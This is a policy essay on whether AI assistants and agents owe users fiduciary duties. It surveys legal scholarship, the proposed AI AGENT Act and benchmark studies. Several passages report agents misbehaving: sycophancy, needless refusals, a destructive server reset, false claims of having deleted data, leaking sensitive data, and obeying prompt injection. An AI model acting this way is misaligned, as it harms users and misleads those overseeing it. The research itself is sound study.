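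The developer also designs the assistant to seem attentive and concerned for the user. Lange treats this design as an undertaking, a commitment to act in the user's interest that a person can make by conduct as well as in words. Users reasonably rely on this commitment as they confide in the assistant and adapt it to their needs. Lange concludes that the developer owes users fiduciary duties because it has discretion over vulnerable people and has invited their reliance.

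Employers are a counterexample to any argument that control alone creates fiduciary duties. They have discretion over their workers' time and livelihoods without being their fiduciaries. Lange accepts this and answers that a fiduciary undertakes to act for someone else, whereas an employer hires people to serve the business and does not present itself as acting for them. This answer works, but it makes the argument depend almost entirely on what counts as an undertaking.

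Lange decides whether there is an undertaking by looking at what the product is for, how much personal information it invites and how long the developer expects people to use it. Friendliness isn't enough, since a shop assistant may be warm and attentive while plainly working for the shop. Once there is an undertaking, all the duties apply, though a companion must do more to meet them than a productivity tool. Lange thinks a general-purpose assistant that someone has used and customised for months will normally qualify. A shopping agent used once might not, even though it spends the user's money. The better ground for that agent's duties is the older one, that the user has delegated a task to it.

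A company could try to avoid the undertaking by denying it in its terms of service. Lange replies that fiduciary law typically enforces undertakings made through conduct even when a contract disclaims them. Marks agrees that a company shouldn't be able to win a user's trust and then use boilerplate to refuse the responsibility. Cheong and colleagues, however, want companies to state clearly that their agents are not fiduciaries, just as financial professionals already disclose whether they are fiduciaries or brokers.

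Both positions can be right if the statement informs users without excusing the company. A notice at sign-up is weak evidence that a user did not rely on a product that then acted as a trusted adviser for six months. A plain warning before each purchase might change what the user expects. Someone who sees fiduciary duties as default contract terms would give that warning legal effect.

The remaining objection is that an assistant is a tool, and the maker of a hammer owes its buyer no loyalty. Erickson answers that ordinary tools don't advise people across many parts of their lives, and that the company would owe the duty in any case. The first point isn't enough to establish a duty, because an encyclopedia also covers many parts of life and its publisher is not a fiduciary. Lange's better answer is that the buyer of a hammer receives a finished product, while the user of a hosted assistant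 receives continuing support from a company that can change the assistant at any time. This also explains why a model running on the user's own computer is a different case.

### Why AI might succeed where platforms failed

Marks uses similar facts to explain why courts and legislatures never adopted Balkin's idea of information fiduciaries. In this account, digital platforms lacked three features of fiduciary relationships: a defined purpose, real delegation by the user, and vulnerability that comes from trust. AI systems often have all three, since companies now market them as advisers, therapists, agents and companions.

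A court would examine how the company markets and designs the system, what the system tells users about itself, and how users rely on it. The system's statements could create the duty. If an assistant began to present itself as a user's therapist, for example, its deployer might owe duties beyond those its advertising implied. Those duties would cover only the role the system took on, so the deployer would not owe everything a doctor owes a patient.

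Marks thinks Ayres and Balkin apply fiduciary standards to fiduciary functions without examining when a relationship becomes fiduciary. Marks also thinks courts can start examining this now, without new legislation, because they have long identified fiduciary relationships from the facts. But with this approach, a company might not learn that it was a fiduciary until it lost a lawsuit.

The argument largely resolves Khan and Pozen's objection that Facebook is too unlike a doctor, since a user who gives an agent a payment card and something to do with it has delegated a specific task. It is a weaker response to their doubts about business models. Desai and Riedl mention Daydream, an AI shopping service that receives a 20% commission. A deployer paid this way has a reason to favour some sellers, whether or not a court calls it a fiduciary.

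### Conflicts and slow harms

Under Lange's rule, a developer must eliminate a conflict of interest or, if it can't, neutralise it, even if the conflict harms nobody. Neutralising a conflict may be harder in AI than in other professions. A financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice, so a firm can try to keep the commission from influencing the advice. But if a developer trains an assistant to keep users engaged, the commercial interest becomes part of what the system learns.

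Lange thinks separate teams, independent review and records of decisions will work only if engineers can also keep engagement out of the training objective. If they can't, in Lange's view, the developer must stop. Taken literally, this would forbid many ways of training a commercial assistant, but not profit. A company that charged a flat subscription and trained its agent only on the quality of purchases would need to change much less.

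The duty of care requires a developer to look for harms that users can't see. Someone prone to delusions may lose touch with reality if an assistant confirms their beliefs over weeks of conversations, and an isolated person may come to depend on the assistant instead of other people. Each reply can look harmless to the user, but the developer can see the pattern in data from many conversations. Lange holds that a developer breaches its duty if it could detect such a pattern and doesn't, even if it could not have prevented the harm.

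When the law imposes a duty to investigate, it usually requires only what is reasonable. Lange would not let the developer decide for itself what is reasonable. Outside reviewers with no commercial ties to the developer would examine its systems and costs, and could publish their findings.

This duty conflicts with privacy, because a developer has to observe its users more closely to find slow harms. Lange accepts that a design chosen to protect privacy, such as one that prevents the company from reading conversations, can limit what the duty of care requires. Choosing the same design to avoid discovering harm would be an evasion. Written records would help reviewers judge the company's reasons, but a company can sincerely value privacy and also be glad not to know about harm. Lange notes the conflict but doesn't resolve it.

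### An assistant that starts to push back

Lange adds duties of candour and good faith to those of loyalty and care, and one example shows what they contribute. A developer decides that users would be better off with an assistant that challenges them more often. It makes the change despite expecting engagement to fall, after telling users what will change and why. But the change overrides the settings of some users who had customised the assistant to work differently.

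The developer has not been disloyal, because it acted against its own commercial interest, and it has not been careless, because there was no pattern of harm for it to miss. By giving notice and reasons, it also met its duty of candour, which is to tell users what they need to know to protect their interests. Without the notice, it would have failed in that duty even if the new version was better. Lange cites research on Replika, a companion app, which found that the share of posts about mental health in a user community rose about fivefold after an undisclosed update changed how the companion behaved.

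The remaining complaint is about the developer's purpose. Good faith requires a fiduciary to use its authority for purposes that fit the relationship and the other person's reasonable expectations. Lange compares the developer to a trustee who invests competently and profitably but lets her own ideology guide the investments. Users signed up for an assistant and did not authorise the developer to impose its view of how they should live. The developer would have been free to build a more challenging assistant from the start, because people would then have known what they were choosing.

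But many assistants need this correction, because training on human ratings tends to make them sycophantic, meaning they agree with users too readily. Lange considers the optimisation behind sycophancy a breach of loyalty and the flattery itself a breach of candour. Correcting the problem would also make an assistant push back more, so loyalty could require a developer to make a revision that good faith seems to forbid.

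The example avoids this clash by assuming there is no harm to correct. In practice the developer must judge whether users are being harmed or simply prefer agreement, and Lange suggests that independent reviewers check that judgment. Offering the new behaviour as a setting would often avoid the problem, but it would not help users who can't recognise that the old behaviour is harming them.

### Can AI agents meet the duties?

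Cheong and colleagues doubt that current agents can do what fiduciary law requires, whoever bears the duty. They cite tests in which one agent reset an entire mail server to delete a single email. Another disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after someone other than its owner called the request urgent. A third told a researcher it had deleted names that were still in its working context. An agent's bill is also harder to estimate than a contractor's usually is, because it depends on how much text the agent processes, which varied by as much as 30 times between runs of the same coding task.

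The duty of care also depends on a standard of competent work. Licensing, professional codes and malpractice cases set that standard for surgeons and brokers, but nothing similar exists for AI agents. Benchmarks rank models but don't define how much care a court should expect from an agent.

These failures don't justify exempting companies from the duties. A courier firm with unreliable vans still owes its customers care and should stop promising overnight delivery. A deployer could similarly limit an agent to tasks it performs reliably, or require approval before it deletes anything. Cheong and colleagues acknowledge that the state of the technology may be different within a year.

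Their legal objection may last longer. Employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment, and courts often decide the scope by asking about personal motives or foreseeable human failings, such as drunkenness. Those questions make little sense for software. The objection has less force against Lange and Marks's proposal, which places the duty directly on the company, so a court can examine the company's own conduct. That conduct would still be difficult to prove, so Cheong and colleagues suggest better records and shifting the burden of proof to the defendant when it controls the evidence.

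Desai and Riedl would rely more on software design. They treat agency law as a specification, a list of goals and harms for engineers to work from. Online commerce already meets part of it, because sites check identities and payment details, and an agent can't spend beyond the user's credit limit. They think developers should add loyalty and disclosure to the usual training goals of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Agents should also explain their plans before taking a step the user can't reverse. A user who had asked for "urgent" delivery could then reject a $150 courier.

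None of the payment checks would catch the $350 phonograph, which was within the user's budget. An explanation from the agent might not reveal the problem either, because, as Desai and Riedl warn, a model's explanation may not match how it reached the decision. Training for loyalty could prevent the purchase, but a company that profits from disloyalty has little reason to do it unless the law requires it or its customers demand it. Good design can therefore help carry out a duty of loyalty, but it is a poor substitute for one.

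### Where loyalty should yield

Human agents must follow only lawful instructions, and they must tell the principal if they refuse an instruction. Cheong and colleagues warn that forcing an AI agent to give one user undivided loyalty could be dangerous, because the agent might ignore its provider's safety rules. Lange lets developers revise an assistant without users' authorisation in order to comply with the law, prevent abuse or protect minors and other third parties. Safety must be the real reason, and the developer must still disclose the change.

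Loyalty should also give way to some honesty toward the people an agent deals with. Riedl and Desai give the example of bots that reserve restaurant tables and resell the reservations, which leaves the restaurant with an empty table if nobody comes. A human agent who conceals the principal can be personally liable on the contract, so the other side has someone to sue, but software can't be sued. Riedl and Desai would therefore train agents to disclose whom they represent, which agency law encourages but doesn't require. The agent could name its user and still keep the user's maximum price secret.

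Kolt goes further and rejects "single-minded loyalty" to users as the goal, because an agent can serve its user while harming others. An agent running an online business might discriminate unfairly on price or buy goods that badly damage the environment. Kolt wants agents to promote a wider range of interests, but leaves open whose interests count and how to weigh them. Kolt's position conflicts with Desai and Riedl's view of the phonograph. If an agent may choose a more expensive supplier for the sake of the environment, it is hard to say why it may not do so for the sake of animals.

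The rule for human agents suggests a compromise. An agent could openly refuse a purchase that its developer considers seriously harmful, and the user could then go elsewhere. It should not follow the developer's values in spending the user's money without telling the user. Refusal works less well against the hoarding of medicine during a shortage, because no single order is harmful enough to refuse. A legal limit on how much each customer may buy would apply equally to every agent, and no developer would have to decide whose needs come first.

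## How the duties would be written into law and tested

The European Union already imposes a best-interests duty on one kind of digital intermediary. Its Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, covers companies that help people share their personal data with businesses. Under Article 12(m), a company that helps people exercise their data rights must act in their best interest, in particular by explaining, before they consent, how a business intends to use the data. The Act's preamble calls this a fiduciary duty. The duty would not cover the secret $450 purchase, because choosing a seller is not an exercise of data rights. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving these rules into another law, the Data Act, and making the scheme voluntary for intermediaries.

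A bill before the U.S. Senate would go further. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* on June 29, 2026, and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on July 21. It went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, according to Senate records, and was pending there when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine analysed it.

Much of the bill is about competition. Online platforms with more than 50 million US customers would have to let users access them through an agent of their choice, on the same terms as the users. The agents would owe their users duties, and companies offering agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency.

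Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026) wrote in a summary of the draft that an agent with access to someone's email and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner". A later release, *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), promised that agents would act in users' best interests. Neither phrase appears in section 3(g) of the draft, which sets out the duties.

### The duties in the AI AGENT Act

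Section 3(g) prohibits an agent from handling a user's purchases, accounts or other online affairs in a way that benefits the agent "to the detriment of the user", will cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or is inconsistent with the user's directions or reasonable expectations. The agent must also act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person in a similar position.

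Other clauses require the agent to protect the user's data and use it only for the delegated task, never for advertising, profiling or sale. The agent must keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request. It can pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's specific and revocable permission, and the second agent then owes the same duties. No contract, terms of service or user consent can waive any of this. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the introduced bill lists the same duties except the limit on delegation.

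The secret $450 purchase would break these rules, though the most obvious clause is awkwardly worded. It forbids benefits to the "custodial user agent", which the draft defines as software, and the software gained nothing from the deal with the seller. A court would probably read the clause to include the company. If it didn't, the purchase would still go against the user's reasonable expectations, which the company could not lower by mentioning seller payments in its terms of service. That limit fits the view of those who doubt that users can consent to such deals. Companies could still charge users a fee, and Davis Wright Tremaine expects the duties to push them toward subscriptions and similar business models.

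A user who insists on a bad purchase is a harder case. Suppose the user tells the agent to buy a $2,000 television on a credit card that is nearly at its limit, and the agent can see that late fees will follow. Buying it would cause foreseeable harm, but buying a cheaper one would go against the user's directions. Obeying one prohibition is no defence to breaking another, and the ban on waivers suggests that the user can't consent to the harm. The agent's safest course is to do nothing, because the prohibitions apply only when it accesses or manages the user's affairs. An agent that refused too often might breach the duty of care, but the draft contains no express duty to carry out instructions.

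The FTC or a court could avoid this result by deciding that a loss the user knowingly chose is not a "harm". That reading works well for someone who pays $25 extra to support a favourite shop. It is less convincing for the late fees, because the clause seems meant to protect people from foreseeable trouble. The FTC could settle the question in the detailed regulations it would have a year to write.

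### Reaching the company

The draft places the duties on software, so it holds the company behind the software responsible indirectly. A provider must take "reasonable measures" to ensure that its agents comply, and a "pattern or practice" of violations counts as a violation by the provider. These rules are enough to cover a secret arrangement with a seller, because a provider that made one could hardly claim to have taken reasonable measures against it.

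It is weaker against unintended bias. If an agent gradually came to favour sellers with large advertising budgets, each user might lose only a few dollars, and the FTC would have to discover the pattern. The fine could then be heavy, since the FTC would treat every affected user as a separate violation. The draft is inconsistent about whether a provider could lose its registration over a single violation. One clause requires the FTC to write rules for removing any provider whose agent "has violated" the duties, without mentioning a pattern.

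A provider is whoever operates or offers the agent, so a developer that only trained the underlying model would owe no duties, even if its training caused the bias. Someone who runs an agent at home for their own use counts as a provider and would have to register with the FTC before the agent could use a platform's interface.

### Proving a breach

Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, doubts that anyone can yet check whether an agent has been faithful. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026), she writes that it is reasonable to demand records of an agent's goals and the steps it took, but points out that there are no reliable explanations of why it took them. When several agents interact, investigators may be unable to trace a bad result to any one of them.

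Shoppers care about status, ethics and looks as well as price and quality, and an agent may have to guess how a particular person weighs them. Goodman warns that a plausible but mistaken guess may be hard to distinguish from self-preferencing, in which a company steers users to its own advantage. The company behind the $450 purchase could say that its agent had inferred that the user liked that seller.

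The records that the draft requires might not settle the matter, because they cover "actions taken" and so would show the purchase at $450 but perhaps not the $425 offer that the agent passed over. The company's contracts with sellers would be better evidence, because it is easier to find a payment than to prove a motive. For the same reason, a flat ban on payments from sellers would be easier to enforce than a ban on benefits that harm the user.

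The draft leaves some checking to independent certification bodies. The law would presume that a certified agent complies with its duties unless someone showed otherwise, which is a weaker version of the safe harbour that Benthall and Shekman imagined. No single provider or platform could own a certifier or supply most of its revenue, though the industry as a whole could supply all of it.

Goodman also worries about the FTC's independence. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's authority to fire the heads of independent agencies, and a politicised FTC would control which AI agents could register. Goodman doesn't think the missing technology is fatal to the bill, because governments can do a lot to help develop auditing.

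Better auditing would not settle who pays for an agent's mistakes. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. The bill doesn't determine when an agent's purchase legally binds the user, or whether the user, the hotel, the platform or the provider bears the loss.

Prompt injection makes this gap more serious. In this attack, someone places instructions in a web page or message, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. For example, a seller's page might get a shopping agent to add an expensive warranty. The user would pay for it, even though the provider gained nothing from the sale and might have taken every reasonable precaution. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that sellers will try to influence agents by ordinary means too, and that regulators may struggle to tell advertising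 aimed at agents from improper interference.

### The Stanford proposal

In *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) propose placing a duty of loyalty to users directly on both the companies that develop consumer agents and those that deploy them, starting with fields such as finance and healthcare. Like most writers, they would not place the duty on the software. This approach is clearer than the AI AGENT Act's, and it also covers the developer whose training biased the model.

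Genasci Smith and colleagues think courts are unlikely to create this duty through agency law, which requires the principal to have direct control over the agent's actions. They conclude that creating it will take a statute or regulation. Marks is more hopeful about the courts but does not rely on agency law.

They think disclosing conflicts of interest is not enough, because it helps only consumers who have the time and skill to evaluate the disclosure and an alternative if they dislike it. An agent's user may never see the options it rejected or how it chose between them. The user may also have let the agent act without asking, even when it accepts a website's terms and conditions. They give the example of Amazon, which doesn't tell users how its shopping agent, Alexa for Shopping, weighs Amazon's own products against other products, or whether advertising relationships affect what the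 agent recommends.

The proposed duty would have four parts:

- Companies would disclose referral fees and other commercial ties that could influence the agent.
- They would not let the agent steer users toward their own products or partners in ways that "materially undermine" users' interests.
- They would use data from the agent's work only to carry out instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to something else.
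- They would get the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions, such as some financial transactions.

Two of these are more lenient than Warner's draft, which forbids advertising and other secondary commercial uses of data even with consent and does not require losses to be material. A company could argue that overpaying by $25 on a $450 purchase does not materially undermine anyone's interests. Across a million users that would total $25 million, so a statute based on the brief should say that small losses count when they are systematic.

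The brief calls on technical standards bodies, federal regulators and Congress to act. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would work with industry on digital credentials for agents. A bank or shop could then check who the user is, which company controls the agent and what the user has authorised. At present an agent often logs in with the user's password, so the bank or shop can't tell it from the user. The FTC would keep the register of agents that Warner proposes, and would receive reports of agents acting without authority or causing financial damage.

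Congress would have the most to do. It would create the duty of loyalty, pass a general privacy law, require the incident reports and make compliance with the new credential standard a condition of registration, which Warner's draft doesn't do. Genasci Smith and colleagues would not leave enforcement to private lawsuits. Users rarely notice that an agent has steered them, and those who do have usually lost too little to justify suing.

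### Can a model recognise a breach?

Researchers began testing language models on fiduciary duties before agents were common. Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, started with more than 18,000 American court opinions that mentioned a breach of fiduciary duty and selected the 1,000 that discussed the subject most. An OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, broke each opinion into steps, each with a situation, an action and the court's view of the action. Just over 500 cases remained after the model discarded those it classified as unsuitable.

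Nay then gave models the situation and the action and asked them to predict the court's view of the action. In one sample case, a bank had allegedly left members of its retirement plan in expensive funds when cheaper ones offered the same service, much as the shopping agent passes over the $425 offer. A model that always gave the same answer would have been right about half the time. Text-davinci-003 was right 78% of the time, its predecessor 73%, and a smaller model from 2020 27%.

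The 78% is hard to interpret because the same model had prepared the answers, so any misreading of an opinion could have appeared in both the question and the prediction. Nay called the results provisional, and paralegals were still reviewing the data. The test also measured whether a model could recognise a breach, which does not show that it would avoid committing one.

### Duties in a contract

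*Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) proposes that companies promise specific duties by contract without waiting for a statute. Greenwood surveyed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found no such duties in any of them. But a company that builds an agent on one of these models could accept the duties in its own terms. Many software suppliers to law firms already do this so that the firms' communications with their clients stay privileged.

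To test the idea, Greenwood gave gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, a sample contract and a list of the user's spending limits and approved sellers. The model responded to 47 requests, 40 from consumers and 7 from businesses. Seven rule-based scorers checked for particular behaviours, such as asking for confirmation before a purchase, and a larger model, gpt-4o, judged whether the model had responded to each request as a faithful agent should.

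The judge passed all 7 business responses and 33 of the 40 consumer ones. All seven failures were refusals. Asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, the agent said it could only carry out transactions with approved sellers. It gave a similar reason for not recommending a restaurant. One refusal seems sensible, since the user had asked for another person's credit report, but most were needlessly cautious. A law like Warner's draft, which punishes harmful actions but includes no duty to act, could encourage more needless refusals.

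The agent also passed the confirmation check on all 47 requests, but a refusal counted as a pass because there was no purchase to confirm. Only three of the requests tested a conflict of interest, and the agent passed all three, although the judge gave it half marks on one in which it recommended televisions without explicitly mentioning any affiliate relationship. Three requests to an old model are far too few to show that a contract can keep an agent loyal.

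### Loyalty under pressure

Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, put models under more pressure by having them negotiate refunds, medical bills, rents and sales for a simulated principal. The benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, combines 252 situations with seven tactics the opponent might use, giving 1,764 scenarios. The opponent follows fixed rules, so it is the same for every model. For instance, if an agent reveals the worst price its principal would accept, the opponent offers exactly that price and refuses to move.

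Liu checks five duties. Loyalty means never agreeing to terms worse than the principal's limit. Authority means asking the principal first when told to, and confidentiality means keeping the principal's limit, weaknesses and sensitive facts secret. A negotiation is a "faithful success" if it ends correctly without breaching any of these three duties. Liu reports the other two separately. Candour means telling the principal the truth about offers, and diligence means pursuing a complaint when a company stonewalls.

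Liu tested 17 open-weight models on 1,435 of the scenarios. The best model achieved faithful success in 75% of them and the worst in 6%. A simple program written for the task reached 92%, so most of the scenarios could be solved. Of the agreements the models reached, 48% involved at least one breach.

Most models were better at respecting the principal's limit than at keeping it secret. In one negotiation, the best model asked an internet provider for a $165 credit but added that its client would complain to regulators unless she got at least $145, and the provider gave her $145. Models also followed planted instructions (prompt injection) in between 5% and 57% of the negotiations that contained them. One model gave away its principal's passport number and home address to satisfy a fake "compliance check".

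Liu tried several remedies on one model. Adding a checklist of fiduciary duties to its instructions made no significant difference. Code that blocked unauthorised agreements stopped nearly all of them but did nothing to stop the model revealing secrets. Another set of instructions reduced breaches, but the model then reached agreement in only 26% of negotiations, down from 59%, and less often succeeded while staying faithful to its user. Greenwood's agent also became less useful when told to be careful.

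These figures may not apply to the best commercial agents, which Liu didn't test. Liu also turned off the models' extended reasoning where possible, and the opponent exploits secrets more aggressively than current models usually do.

### What behaviour can show

Both tests would probably have missed the secret $450 purchase. Liu's loyalty check would pass it because it is below the user's $500 limit. Liu separately scores a deal as (v − r)/(v* − r), where v is the value of the deal the agent got, r the value of the worst acceptable deal, and v* the value of the best deal a faithful agent could have got. If value is measured as dollars saved below $500, the purchase scores 50/75, or about 0.67, while the $425 offer scores 1. But a loyal agent that paid $450 because it searched badly would also score 0.67, and Liu's scenarios don't include payments to the agent's company for favouring a seller.

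Researchers could better test for this kind of disloyalty by giving an agent the same shopping request many times, with and without a payment from one seller to the company. If the agent chose that seller more often when there was a payment, the payment must have influenced it. This could establish a breach without relying on the agent's explanation. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence of loyalty, since it would cover only the products, sellers and model version they tested.

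Even a perfect test result would not satisfy Lange, who considers an unresolved conflict of interest a breach whether or not it affects the agent's choices. To find such a conflict, an auditor would need to see the company's contracts and training objectives. Greenwood acknowledges that the tests can't detect incentives introduced in training or show whether an agent stays loyal through a long interaction. The tests also don't measure whether individually loyal decisions add up to harm in the market.

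Financial advice is a promising field for combining tests of behaviour with inspection of companies, because advisers already owe fiduciary duties. Andrew Lo and Jillian Ross of MIT have begun to examine how language models differ from older automated investment advisers in meeting the duties of care and loyalty. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Lo & Ross on Large Language Models and Fiduciary Duty* (2026), they propose a research agenda that includes compliance modules for AI advisers and standards designed with regulators.
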